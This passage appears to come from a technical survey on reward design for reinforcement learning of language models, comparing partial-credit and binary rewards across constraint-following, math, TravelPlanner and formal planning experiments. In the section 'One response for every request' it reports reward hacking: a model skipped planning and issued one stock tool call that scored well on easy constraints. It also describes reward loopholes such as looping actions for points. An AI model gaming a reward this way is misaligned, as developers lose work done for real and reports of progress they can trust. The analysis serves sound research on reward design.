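With partial credit, training favours the policy that never succeeds. Lowering the credit for meeting three requirements to 0.4 would reverse this preference, but training would then favour the safe policy over one that succeeds 30% of the time. For any positive amount of partial credit, a risky policy with a low enough success rate will score lower than a safe one that always falls short.

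Which policy is better depends on the task. A program that handles three of five file formats may be useful, in which case the developer may prefer the safe policy. But a chemical synthesis that gets only three of five steps right doesn't produce the molecule.

A policy that always succeeds is optimal under both rewards, because it always scores 1, the maximum. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, for a reward that counts how many intermediate results from a reference solution an attempt reaches. Their proof requires a rule that reaching the final answer counts as reaching every intermediate result. Without it, a failed attempt that followed the reference closely could outscore a correct answer found by another route.

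This gives little assurance about a model that can't always succeed. The proof identifies the best of all possible policies, but training can only produce policies that the model can learn. If the best of these succeeds half the time, the ranking in the table can still be wrong. Fu and colleagues suggest that their result applies when a model has plenty of room to write, and that it doesn't cover their experiments on real mathematics problems, which had tighter length limits.

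### How a likely, mediocre output displaces a rare, excellent one

Even if both rewards have the same best policy, partial credit can slow the search for it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens for a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs. Each output has a raw score, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

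In the simplest case, the outputs have orthonormal features, which means that training on one output doesn't directly affect the logit of another. The logit of each output then changes at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

This formula includes an output's current probability because the policy learns mostly from what it already tends to write. For example, if three outputs have probabilities of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69 and rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, their average reward, weighted by probability, is 0.01 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.8 − 0.69 × 1 = −0.44.

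| Output | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Rate of change of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 1.44 | +0.0144 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.24 | +0.3720 |
| Bad | 0.69 | −1 | −0.56 | −0.3864 |

The best output has the largest advantage, but the logit of the mediocre one grows about 26 times faster because the policy produces it 30 times as often. Repeating the update, with these rates as the changes in the logits, gives:

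| Updates | Best | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 30% | 69% |
| 1 | 1.11% | 48% | 51% |
| 2 | 1.04% | 69% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.64% | 91% | 8% |

The probability of the best output rises slightly at first, as the bad output becomes less likely, and then falls to about 0.04% before it recovers. By then the policy almost always writes the mediocre output, the average reward is close to 0.8, and each update barely changes the policy. The best output needs more than 10,000 updates to reach a probability of 50%.

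Now give the mediocre output a reward of −1 as well. The average falls to −0.98.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Rate of change of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 1.98 | +0.0198 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | −1 | −0.02 | −0.0060 |
| Bad | 0.69 | −1 | −0.02 | −0.0138 |

Only the best output's logit grows, and that output reaches a probability of 50% in fewer than 50 updates. The second reward is less accurate, because it gives a fairly good output no credit, but it trains the model to produce the best output far sooner.

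Training makes a partly correct output more likely only while its reward is above the policy's average reward. As the policy improves, that average can rise above the partial score, and training then makes the output less likely. Partial credit can hold the model back if the policy converges on the partly correct output before this happens.

Smaller partial credit makes training favor the mediocre output less. If the probabilities are the same and the rewards are 0 for the bad output and 1 for the best, the mediocre output's logit grows 22 times as fast as the best one's when the mediocre output's reward is 0.8, 12 times as fast when it is 0.5, and about twice as fast when it is 0.1. But reducing partial credit works poorly with GRPO, which divides by the spread of the scores in each group. In a group without a full success, this makes a partial score of 0.1 as influential as one of 0.8.

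### What the theorem covers

Shang and colleagues prove that the mediocre reward can delay learning by an arbitrarily long time if π, the initial probability of the best output, is low enough. As π shrinks, the time to reach a nearly perfect average reward grows at least as fast as 1/π^(14/13) with the mediocre reward in place, but no faster than 1/π if that reward is lowered to match that of the bad outputs.

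These two powers are close, so the proven ratio between the times grows slowly. Making the best output a thousand times rarer raises that ratio by a factor of only about 1.7. The difference in the worked example is much larger than we would expect from the theorem alone.

The proof also relies on strong assumptions. It covers one prompt with a finite set of outputs, whose logits depend linearly on the model's parameters. Training follows the exact average update in very small steps, without sampling. With rewards of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the bad ones, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million and the bad outputs with a combined probability between 4% and 8%, so the mediocre output starts with at least 92%.

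The policy can stall even when the theorem's conditions aren't met. Neither the worked example nor Shang and colleagues' simulations meet them, yet the policy stalled in both. In the simulations, the mediocre output started at 50% and the best at between 5% and 15%. The policy stalled with both sampled and exact updates, and for longer when the best output was rarer.

GRPO can make a model less likely to get stuck at partial credit, because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If 95 attempts in a group score 0.5 and one scores 1, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 9.7. But the model has to produce a successful attempt first. If each attempt has a 0.04% chance of success, only about 4% of groups of 96 attempts would contain one.

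### When almost right is close to right

The assumption of orthonormal features matters most in practice, because training on one answer usually affects similar answers. If a program is correct except for one missing check, training the model to produce it probably makes the complete program more likely too. A program that prints memorized answers to the easy tests may earn the same score without helping the model learn to write a correct one.

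Shang and colleagues represent this similarity by the inner product of the two outputs' features. It adds a term to the growth of the best output's logit, equal to the inner product times the mediocre output's own contribution of 0.372. In the example, with features of length 1, the first update gives:

| Inner product of best and mediocre | Rate of change of the best output's logit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0144 + 0.5 × 0.372 = +0.200 |
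| 0 | +0.014 |
| −0.5 | 0.0144 − 0.5 × 0.372 = −0.172 |

When the inner product between the mediocre and best outputs is positive, making the mediocre output more likely also makes the best one more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that for some ranges of similarity, rewarding the mediocre output then causes no serious delay. If the two outputs are similar enough, denying credit to the mediocre one can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one. When the inner product is negative, the delay gets worse, and from some starting points the policy never does better than the mediocre output.

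The same partial credit can be necessary, harmless or disastrous, depending on how much an answer must change to become fully correct. A developer can't tell this from the scores, because an answer that meets four of five requirements may need one small correction or a completely different approach.

### The two-constraint experiment

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. They added the same two constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. They trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with 96 attempts per prompt.

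One pair of constraints required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The model initially met one constraint much more often than the other. It learned only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the binary reward.

However, the binary reward was unreliable. The model learned both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even when the random seed was the same, because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic changed which responses the model wrote. Success depended on whether the model wrote enough fully correct responses early in training.

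A second pair of constraints required the response to contain exactly 13 numbers and to put every word on a new line. The model initially met the two about equally often, and both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, using different pairs of constraints.

They also found pairs where partial credit did as well as the binary reward or better, even though one constraint started out much easier:

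| Constraints for Qwen3-1.7B | Partial credit | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a verb; follow the alphabet word by word | Learned only the easier one | Learned both in about half the runs |
| Use every standard punctuation mark; mention seven names from a list | Learned both | Learned both |
| Start with a verb; count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7 | Learned both | Learned neither |

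The first and last pairs both include the constraint about starting with a verb, so the difference must come from the other constraint or from how the two interact. The multiples of 7 between 10 and 50 are the same six numbers for every prompt, so a model that has found them once can repeat them, whereas following the alphabet requires a new choice at every word. This may explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test it.

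The last pair also shows how partial credit can help with a hard constraint. Suppose 30% of the model's attempts start with a verb and 1% meet the harder constraint. If the two are independent, 0.3% meet both. In groups of 96 attempts, about 62% contain an attempt that meets the harder constraint, but only about 25% contain one that meets both. Partial credit can therefore reinforce the harder constraint in many groups where a binary reward gives no signal.

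The models are small and learn the same two constraints on every prompt, so the results show that each outcome can happen, but not how often it would happen on varied problems.

### When full success is too rare

The case for partial credit gets stronger as a task gets longer. If a task has *n* independent parts and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it gets them all right with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.8, that is 11% with 10 parts and 0.001% with 50.

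Fu and colleagues compared rewards by their signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the useful part of an update relative to its random variation. For a task with *n* parts, each completed with probability *p*, this ratio is proportional to *p*^(*n*/2) with a binary reward. With partial credit equal to the share of parts completed, it is proportional to 1/√*n* under some further conditions. The number of attempts needed for an equally reliable update grows with the inverse square of the ratio. If *p* = 0.8, a task with 50 parts therefore needs about 7,500 times as many attempts as one with 10 parts under a binary reward, and five times as many under partial credit.

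They tested this on GSM-Infinite, which generates math problems of adjustable length. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each reward, using the same amount of training text. Another language model, Gemini, judged how many of the reference solution's intermediate results each attempt had reached. One version of partial credit scored each attempt as a whole, while the other divided it into four segments and credited each segment with the new results it reached.

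| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Binary | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Partial credit, whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Partial credit, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, the binary reward did slightly better than partial credit by segment. At 16 steps, the binary reward barely improved the model, while both kinds of partial credit raised the success rate to a third or more. At 24 steps, only the version that credited segments separately improved the model much. Rewarding logical correctness did worse than the binary reward at every length, probably because a step can be correct without bringing the model closer to the answer.

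The comparison somewhat favours partial credit, which used the full reference solution, while the binary reward needed only the final answer. But two other methods that used reference solutions also did much worse than partial credit on the longer problems, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the gain.

The gains were smaller on real mathematics problems. After training on hard problems from the Polaris dataset, the success rate on those problems was 25.8% with partial credit and 20.3% with the binary reward. On held-out problems, the rates were 45.9% and 44.1%. Partial credit scored higher on one mathematics competition, HMMT 2025 (37.9% against 35.4%), but lower on another, AIME 2025 (53.5% against 56.0%).

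Fu and colleagues also chose problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had never solved in 16 tries of up to 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models write). They trained one copy with a limit of 4,000 tokens, where it had no successes, and another with a limit of 8,000. With 16,000 tokens at test time, both copies did better than the strongest rival method. Partial credit can therefore teach a model something even when a binary reward would always be 0.

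Surprisingly, the copy trained with the shorter limit did better. The copy trained with the longer limit had learned to stop reasoning early and guess. Fu and colleagues suspect that when a limit makes success possible but difficult, the model is rewarded for hurried answers, whereas when a limit rules out success, the model can be rewarded only for progress. If so, the effect of partial credit depends on the limit as well as on the model's ability.

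Results on instructions with several constraints provide weaker evidence in the same direction. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) reports that, on prompts with five constraints, a model trained with a modified version of GRPO met all five about 20% of the time, compared with about 12% for the standard version. The modifications were meant to preserve a learning signal when full success is rare, but they included more than a shaped reward, so partial credit may account for only part of the gain.

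### Checking the conditions before training

These results suggest measuring three things before choosing a reward: how often the untrained model fully succeeds, how unequal the parts of the task are, and whether partly correct outputs resemble correct ones. A developer can estimate all three with less compute than a full training run requires.

1. Have the model make many attempts at a sample of the training problems, and record each requirement separately. If 300 attempts at similar problems include no full success, the true rate is probably below 1%. Look at the rate for each kind of problem as well, because an average can hide a set of problems that the model never solves.
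2. Compare how often the model meets each requirement, alone and together with the others. If it meets the hard requirement less often when it meets the easy one, reinforcing the easy one may make full success rarer.
3. Estimate the pull of the partly correct attempts. Multiply their share of all attempts by the distance of their average score from the overall average, and do the same for full successes. Suppose 0.2% of attempts score 1, 40% score 0.5 and the rest score 0. The overall average is 0.202, and the pull of the partly correct attempts is about 75 times as strong. This treats each class of attempts as a single output, so it is only a rough warning.
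4. Test similarity directly. Fine-tune a copy of the model briefly on its own partly correct attempts, then check whether known correct answers have become more or less probable.
5. Run both rewards briefly, several times each. A single run could have given either verdict on the binary reward in the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B.

During the trial runs, the developer should plot how often the model fully succeeds and how often it meets each requirement, because the average partial score doesn't show whether the model ever fully succeeds. If the rate for the easy requirement approaches 100% while the rate of full success stays flat or falls, the policy is probably stalling.

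| What the untrained model does | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| It fully succeeds at least once in most groups of attempts | Binary reward |
| It succeeds rarely, and partly correct attempts are common but unlike correct ones | Binary reward, with larger groups and several runs |
| It almost never succeeds, but sometimes meets each requirement | Partial credit, then a binary reward |
| It never meets the hardest requirement | Finer partial credit for that requirement, easier problems or a supervised warm start |

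The last row is there because ordinary partial credit can't reinforce meeting a requirement that no attempt meets. It would reward only meeting the easy requirements, and having many easy tests makes this worse.

The switch in the third row, from partial credit to a binary reward, has some experimental support. Shang and colleagues cite work by Yiyou Sun and others on models that almost never produced a fully correct output at first. Making the switch gave better results than using a binary reward throughout. The switch also restores the developer's original ranking of the policies, so a safe policy that never succeeds no longer beats a risky one that sometimes does. It should come once full successes appear regularly but before the policy has settled on partly correct answers. No experiment has yet established a general threshold for that point, so a developer has to find it by watching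 the success rates.

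## How is credit given to a plan that misses its goal?

Whether partial credit helps depends largely on how close a partly correct output is to a correct one. A program can sometimes measure that distance exactly for a plan, and the result can contradict a simple count of what the plan achieved.

### What a plan is and how a program checks it

In classical planning, the simplest formal setting, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it changes. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) defines a goal as a list of facts, and a state reaches the goal if it includes all of them. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, where each action's preconditions are true when it happens.

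Blocksworld, a standard test of planning, has lettered blocks, a table and a hand that can hold one block. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) gives its rules and four actions in PDDL, the usual formal language for planning problems.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
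| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y | X is on Y, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y |

A plan validator simulates the plan from the initial state. VAL, the validator used in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), checks each action's preconditions and then whether the final state satisfies the goal. It accepts any plan that works, so it doesn't need a reference plan. Its verdict is binary, but the simulation also shows where a plan failed and which goal facts were true at the end.

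### Progress that has to be undone

The simplest partial credit is the share of goal facts that are true when the plan stops. A three-block puzzle that Gerald Sussman described in his doctoral research shows how this can go wrong. He presented it as a problem for planning programs of the early 1970s, which tried to finish one goal before starting the next.

Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The two goals are to have A on B and B on C. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to place it. The shortest solution is to move C to the table, B onto C and then A onto B, which takes six actions.

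| What the plan does before it stops | Goals met | Actions still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 2 | 6 |
| Moves C to the table | 0 of 2 | 4 |
| Moves B onto C | 1 of 2 | 8 |
| Moves C to the table, then A onto B | 1 of 2 | 6 |

Moving B onto C first earns half the credit but leaves the plan further from the goal than doing nothing, because A is now under two blocks and B has to come off C again. The correct first move, putting C on the table, earns no credit.

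Suppose that two of eight attempts stop after moving B onto C, and the other six stop after moving C to the table. GRPO gives the first two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so training makes the useful move, C to the table, less likely.

A developer who knows the puzzle can give credit for putting B on C only if C is on the table. That requires knowing the order in which a plan must meet its goals. For an unfamiliar problem, the developer may have to solve the problem first to find that order.

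### Three ways to score a trip

Several training experiments use TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 1,225 requests for travel itineraries. A request gives details such as the cities, dates and budget. The model usually searches a database of nearly four million records for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes a plan for each day. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, list two kinds of rule that a program checks:

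- Eight commonsense constraints apply to every trip. For example, every hotel must exist in the database, the route must make sense, and no restaurant may appear twice.
- Five hard constraints cover the budget, house rules, room type, cuisine and transport. Easy requests specify only a budget.

An itinerary passes only if it meets every constraint that applies. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) turned these checks into a reward with several levels of detail:

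reward = F × (λ₁ × share of commonsense constraints met + λ₂ × share of hard constraints met + λ₃ × all commonsense met + λ₄ × all hard met + λ₅ × everything met)

F is a gate that equals 1 if the itinerary has the required format and 0 otherwise. The three "all" and "everything" terms are also 0 or 1. The dense reward sets all five weights to 1. The category reward keeps only the last three terms, and the sparse reward keeps only the last one.

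An itinerary that meets all eight commonsense constraints and four of five hard ones gets a dense reward of 1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2.8 out of 5. It gets 1 out of 3 when scored by category and 0 under the sparse reward.

| Itinerary | Dense | By category | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 of 8 commonsense, 4 of 5 hard | 2.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 of 8 commonsense, 4 of 5 hard | 1.68 | 0 | 0 |
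| Wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dense reward is stricter than a plain count of constraints met. The itinerary in the second row meets 12 of 13 constraints, or 92%, but gets 56% of the maximum reward. Meeting the last constraint would add 2.2 points, of which 2 are for completing the category and the whole plan.

Zhu and colleagues state that all three versions have the same optimal policy, but this claim applies only to a model that can learn to satisfy every request.

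All three versions also treat the budget as either met or missed, so a trip that is $10 over budget loses as much as one that is $1,000 over. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) instead subtracts a penalty that grows with the overspending. Its system passed 52.65% of the test requests, but it also splits the trip among several copies of the model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

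### Planner-R1: a small model that needed partial credit

Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on 180 requests without a supervised warm start. They ran each setting five times for 500 steps. These are the average shares of the 1,000 test requests that the models passed:

| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Dense | 39.9% | 42.3% |
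| By category | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Sparse | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| Dense, then by category, then sparse | 27.1% | 47.0% |

With the 8B model, three of five runs collapsed under the category reward and all five under the sparse reward. The 32B model passed more than 42% under every reward, but its 95% confidence intervals ranged from about ±7 to ±14 points, so its results are weak evidence for ranking the rewards.

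The 8B model produced no itineraries in the required format on the test requests before training, and it still produced none after 500 steps with the sparse reward. The dense reward gives some credit to almost any readable itinerary, because even a poor one usually meets a few constraints. Much of the dense reward's advantage may therefore have come from teaching the model to finish its searches and write an answer in the right format, rather than to plan better.

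The category reward got the model past that stage, and nearly all its test answers had the right format. On average, 48.6% of them met all the hard constraints, slightly more than under the dense reward, but only 30.2% met all the commonsense constraints, compared with 69.0% under the dense reward. This pattern would arise if the collapsed runs learned to satisfy the hard constraints and then stalled with one point out of three. Because the model had to meet all eight commonsense constraints to earn credit for them, improving on one usually earned nothing.

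The 32B model had a 0.6% success rate before this training. If that rate also applied to the training requests, about one request in 21 would have a success among its eight attempts. Each training step used 16 requests, so the sparse reward would provide a signal in slightly more than half of the steps.

When Zhu and colleagues trained both models for longer with the dense reward, the 8B model nearly caught up with the 32B model, peaking at 56.4% compared with 56.9%. It also reached 90% of the larger model's peak with less than a third of the computation, not counting the computation used to generate the attempts.

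### STAR: little difference after a warm start

Wu and colleagues used essentially the same rewards on smaller models and got a very different result. Their training procedure, STAR, warm-starts the model on 1,198 successful attempts by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, then trains it with GRPO on 1,000 new requests. The table gives success rates on the same 1,000 test requests.

| Model | Warm start only | Dense | By category | Sparse | Staged |
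|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3B | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7B | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Even the 1.5B model, less than a fifth the size of the one that collapsed in Planner-R1, did about as well with sparse rewards as with dense ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from the staged reward, which moves from dense to sparse during training, while large ones do better with the dense reward. But the differences are only a few points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The pattern was reversed in Planner-R1, where the staged reward did worse than the dense one for the smaller model and had the highest average for the larger one.

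That also makes it hard to say when to switch from partial credit to a binary reward. Both studies switched on a fixed schedule, regardless of how often the model succeeded. Planner-R1's 8B model had only 100 steps of dense rewards before 300 steps of the category reward. Most runs that used the category reward from the start had collapsed.

### Does the warm start explain the difference?

The warm start probably explains much of it. If every request were equally difficult, 44% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success at a 6.9% success rate, and 83% would at a 19.7% rate. The real shares are lower because the successes are concentrated on the easier requests, but still far above zero.

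A model can also learn from sparse rewards without a warm start if it succeeds occasionally, as Planner-R1's 32B model did. *CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it uses Qwen3-8B, the model that collapsed in Planner-R1. Given the travel information directly, so that it didn't have to search, the model passed 2.2% of 180 test requests before training. After GRPO with a binary reward, apparently without a warm start, it passed 45.0%. Another 8B model that initially passed none of these requests reached only 5.6%.

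The deciding factor, then, seems to be whether the model sometimes succeeds at the start of training. A warm start, a larger model or an easier version of the task can make this happen. Neither Planner-R1 nor STAR tested this directly by training the same model on the same requests with sparse rewards, once with a warm start and once without. The two studies also differ in their training requests and model families. In STAR, a second language model converts the itinerary into the format the checker needs, which removes some of the difficulty that Planner-R1's 8B model never overcame.

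Qi and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's success rate further, to 56.1%, by adding a reward for how much the probabilities of the model's output change when the constraints are deleted from the prompt. This reward doesn't count constraints, but it can still distinguish between attempts that all fail. However, it is just as high when the model reacts to a constraint by violating it, so the model has to learn from the binary reward which reaction is right.

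The choice of training requests can matter more than the choice of reward. With the staged reward, Wu and colleagues' warm-started 3B model reached 49.9% when trained on requests of mixed difficulty, 45.3% when trained only on easy ones and 25.9% when trained only on hard ones. The mixture therefore beat the hard requests by 24 points, while the best reward for this model beat the worst by about 3. Training only on hard requests gave the lowest score even though the staged reward gave some partial credit during the first four of the five passes through the data.

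### What the models could do outside travel planning

Wu and colleagues also tested the STAR models on seven sets of factual questions that the models could research in Wikipedia. Training included no such questions. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Warm start only | Dense | By category | Sparse | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| 3B | 30.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 35.0% |
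| 7B | 41.9% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% |

The 7B model trained with the dense reward was the best at planning trips, but its accuracy on these questions was 5.2 points lower than before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to overly dense rewards, which they think make the model overfit to travel planning. Density can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by 3.2 points with the sparse reward but didn't fall with the category reward, whose density is between the two.

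For both the 7B and 1.5B models, the two rewards that worked best on travel planning worked worst on the questions. Specialization in travel planning, whichever reward produces it, may therefore be the better explanation. But the 3B model did best on both tests with the staged reward, so it doesn't show this trade-off.

### One response for every request

Partial credit can also reward a model that has stopped planning. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B with a reward taken from TravelPlanner's original evaluation. This reward gave credit for meeting easy constraints and checked the hard ones only after the itinerary had met all the easy ones.

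The model's score rose steadily, but it gave essentially the same response to every request. It skipped the searches and called a tool named Planner with an instruction to produce an itinerary that fit the request. The call ended the conversation, and certain wordings of it reliably earned a high reward. Almost all of that reward came from the easy constraints.

This gate made reward hacking more attractive, although developers usually add gates to prevent it. It withheld credit for hard constraints, such as finding suitable restaurants and staying within budget, unless the attempt also met every easy constraint. The model therefore couldn't learn anything about the hard constraints until it got all the easy ones right.

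Penaloza and colleagues replaced the single gate with a separate one for each easy constraint. If the itinerary meets that constraint, the new reward immediately checks the corresponding hard one. For example, once the model has booked a restaurant, the program checks whether the food meets the traveller's dietary restrictions. The model can still earn credit for easy constraints, but an attempt that also satisfies one specific request now scores higher than one that doesn't, even if the rest of the itinerary is wrong.

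Planner-R1's formula avoids the problem in another way, by giving credit for hard constraints whether or not the itinerary meets the commonsense ones. It may still give some unearned credit, because several commonsense constraints only forbid things. For example, an itinerary with no restaurants passes the rule against repeating one. A developer can find such unearned credit before training by scoring an empty plan and a generic one.

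### Rewards from a plan validator

In formal planning, the validator itself can supply several levels of reward. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to write plans for ten kinds of problem, or domains, including Blocksworld and several transport tasks. They based the reward on VAL's report:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan is valid and reaches the goal | 1 |
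| The plan is valid up to its end but misses the goal | 0.1 |
| The plan has a syntax error or fails in some other way | 0 |
| An action's preconditions are not met | −0.1 |

The order of the last two levels is strange, because a plan that VAL can't read gets a higher reward than a readable plan with one impossible action, although the second is usually closer to a solution. GRPO can turn this small difference in reward into a large advantage. Belcamino and colleagues used groups of three attempts. If one attempt has a syntax error and the other two have unmet preconditions, the unreadable plan gets an advantage of +1.41, the same as a perfect plan would get alongside two failures with equal rewards.

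Swapping the two values would fix the order, but a plan whose first action is impossible would still score the same as one that goes wrong at the tenth. Giving credit for each action that can be carried out would separate these plans, but the model could then earn points by picking up a block and putting it down again.

The practical harm was probably limited, because the model had already learned the notation in a warm start. Belcamino and colleagues added the warm start because the untrained model almost never earned a reward. Their results, each from a single training run, were as follows:

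| Training | Valid plans, familiar domains | Valid plans, two new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, standard notation, three passes through the data | 82.9% | 0% |
| Supervised, compact notation, three passes | 72.2% | 0% |
| Supervised, compact notation, one pass, then validator reward | 78.1% | 0% |

The compact notation leaves out details such as the time of each action. After one supervised pass, the model wrote valid plans for 51.9% of the familiar problems. Half a pass with the validator reward raised this to 80.1%. The figure in the table is slightly lower.

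For a model that used the compact notation, the validator reward worked better on average than two more passes of supervised training. In Blocksworld, 92% of plans were valid with the validator reward, compared with 4% with the extra supervised training. In a parking domain, however, the figures were 14% and 62%. Each pass with the validator reward took about five times as long as a supervised pass, so it saved no time overall.

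One likely reason for the gain is that supervised training teaches the model to copy one particular plan, while the validator rewards any plan that works. We can't tell whether the intermediate rewards helped, because none of the runs used a plain reward of 1 or 0.

The validator reward did not improve performance in the new domains. The models' plans there had correct syntax and seldom included impossible actions, but they went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The reward scheme would give such a plan 0.1. The reward can't have caused this behaviour, since the models with only supervised training did the same, but it does little to discourage wandering. When every attempt in a group wanders, they all get 0.1 and the model learns nothing from them.

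### Labelling every step

A verifier must measure how each action changes the distance to the goal in order to distinguish progress from wandering. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) calculates this change with an optimal planner, a program guaranteed to find a shortest plan if one exists, and sorts actions into five classes.

| Label | Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
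| Non-executable | 0 | The preconditions are not met | Picking up A while C is on it |
| Dead end | 0.25 | The goal is now out of reach | Pushing a box into a corner from which it can't be moved |
| Backtracking | 0.5 | The shortest plan from here returns to an earlier state | Picking up B at the start of Sussman's puzzle |
| Suboptimal | 0.75 | The action is possible but belongs to no shortest plan | Taking a longer route without turning back |
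| Optimal | 1 | The action belongs to a shortest plan | Lifting C off A at the start of Sussman's puzzle |

These labels correct the mistake caused by counting goals. Lifting C off A now scores 1, and picking up B to put it on C scores 0.5.

Whether an impossible action or a dead end should rank lowest depends on how the system treats impossible actions. VAL rejects any plan that contains one, so an impossible action is at least as bad as a dead end. If a robot's software instead rejects only the command and waits for another, the impossible action does no harm, but a dead end still makes the goal unreachable.

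Adding up the scores would also create a loophole. In Sussman's puzzle, picking up B scores 0.5 because the model will have to put it down again. Once the hand holds B, putting it down scores 1 because it is the optimal action. A model could repeat these two actions and collect 1.5 points each time. Averaging the scores would remove the reward for repetition, although the loop would still average 0.75.

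The labels take much more computation than validating a plan does. VAL only has to follow the plan it receives, while the optimal planner has to search for the best continuation after each action. Labeling eight attempts of ten actions each would take about 80 searches for a single training problem, and the searches can become extremely slow as problems grow.

Pisano and Navigli avoided most of this computational burden by labelling the steps in advance and using fairly small problems. They produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems, whose shortest plans averaged about eight actions. Labelling needs only ordinary processors, and many can run in parallel. They left out problems with very long plans, mainly because they expected language models to have trouble learning from them.

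They used the labels to train process reward models, which can score steps without a planner. One model had been trained only on PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions with human labels for each step. Adding the planning data raised its F1 score from 54.6 to 90.8 for finding the first wrong step in a plan. F1 here combines accuracy on flawed plans and on sound ones. In a domain absent from the training data, the score rose from 25.7 to 80.7. The score also rose from 27.6 to 33.5 on reasoning in subjects such as biology, physics and medicine.

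The result in the new domain contrasts with the 0% that Belcamino and colleagues found, perhaps because recognizing a bad step is easier than choosing a sequence of good ones. The comparison is rough because the scorer had 7 billion parameters rather than 1.7 billion, and the shortest plans in its new domain averaged fewer than seven actions. Pisano and Navigli tested the scorers on finding errors rather than on training a planner, so it is unclear whether the scores would help a model plan in an unfamiliar domain.

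## How is reaching the goal weighed against taking fewer steps?

A verifier that checks only the result gives a plan that reaches its goal in thirty steps the same reward as one that reaches it in ten. Using an optimal planner to label every action would distinguish the two plans, but it requires a search for each action, so developers usually make the reward depend on the number of steps instead.

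In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a model to check for unnecessary tool calls in 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. It flagged at least one unnecessary call in 83% of the attempts and classed 68% of all calls as removable. Each call also increases the computation needed for later ones, because its result stays in the text that the model processes at every turn.

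### Five ways to charge for steps

In these formulas, S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of steps. The weights are only examples.

| Form | Example | Success in 10 steps | Success in 30 steps | Failure after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per step | S − 0.02*n* | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Discount factor | S × 0.98ⁿ | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Best-known cost / actual cost | S × 10/*n* | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
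| Bonus paid only on success | S × (1 + 0.2 × (1 − *n*/50)) | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Penalty beyond a budget of 15 | S − 0.02 × (steps over 15) | 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

A discount factor of 0.98 reduces the remaining reward by 2% at each step, so a success after 200 steps earns only about 1.8% of the full reward.

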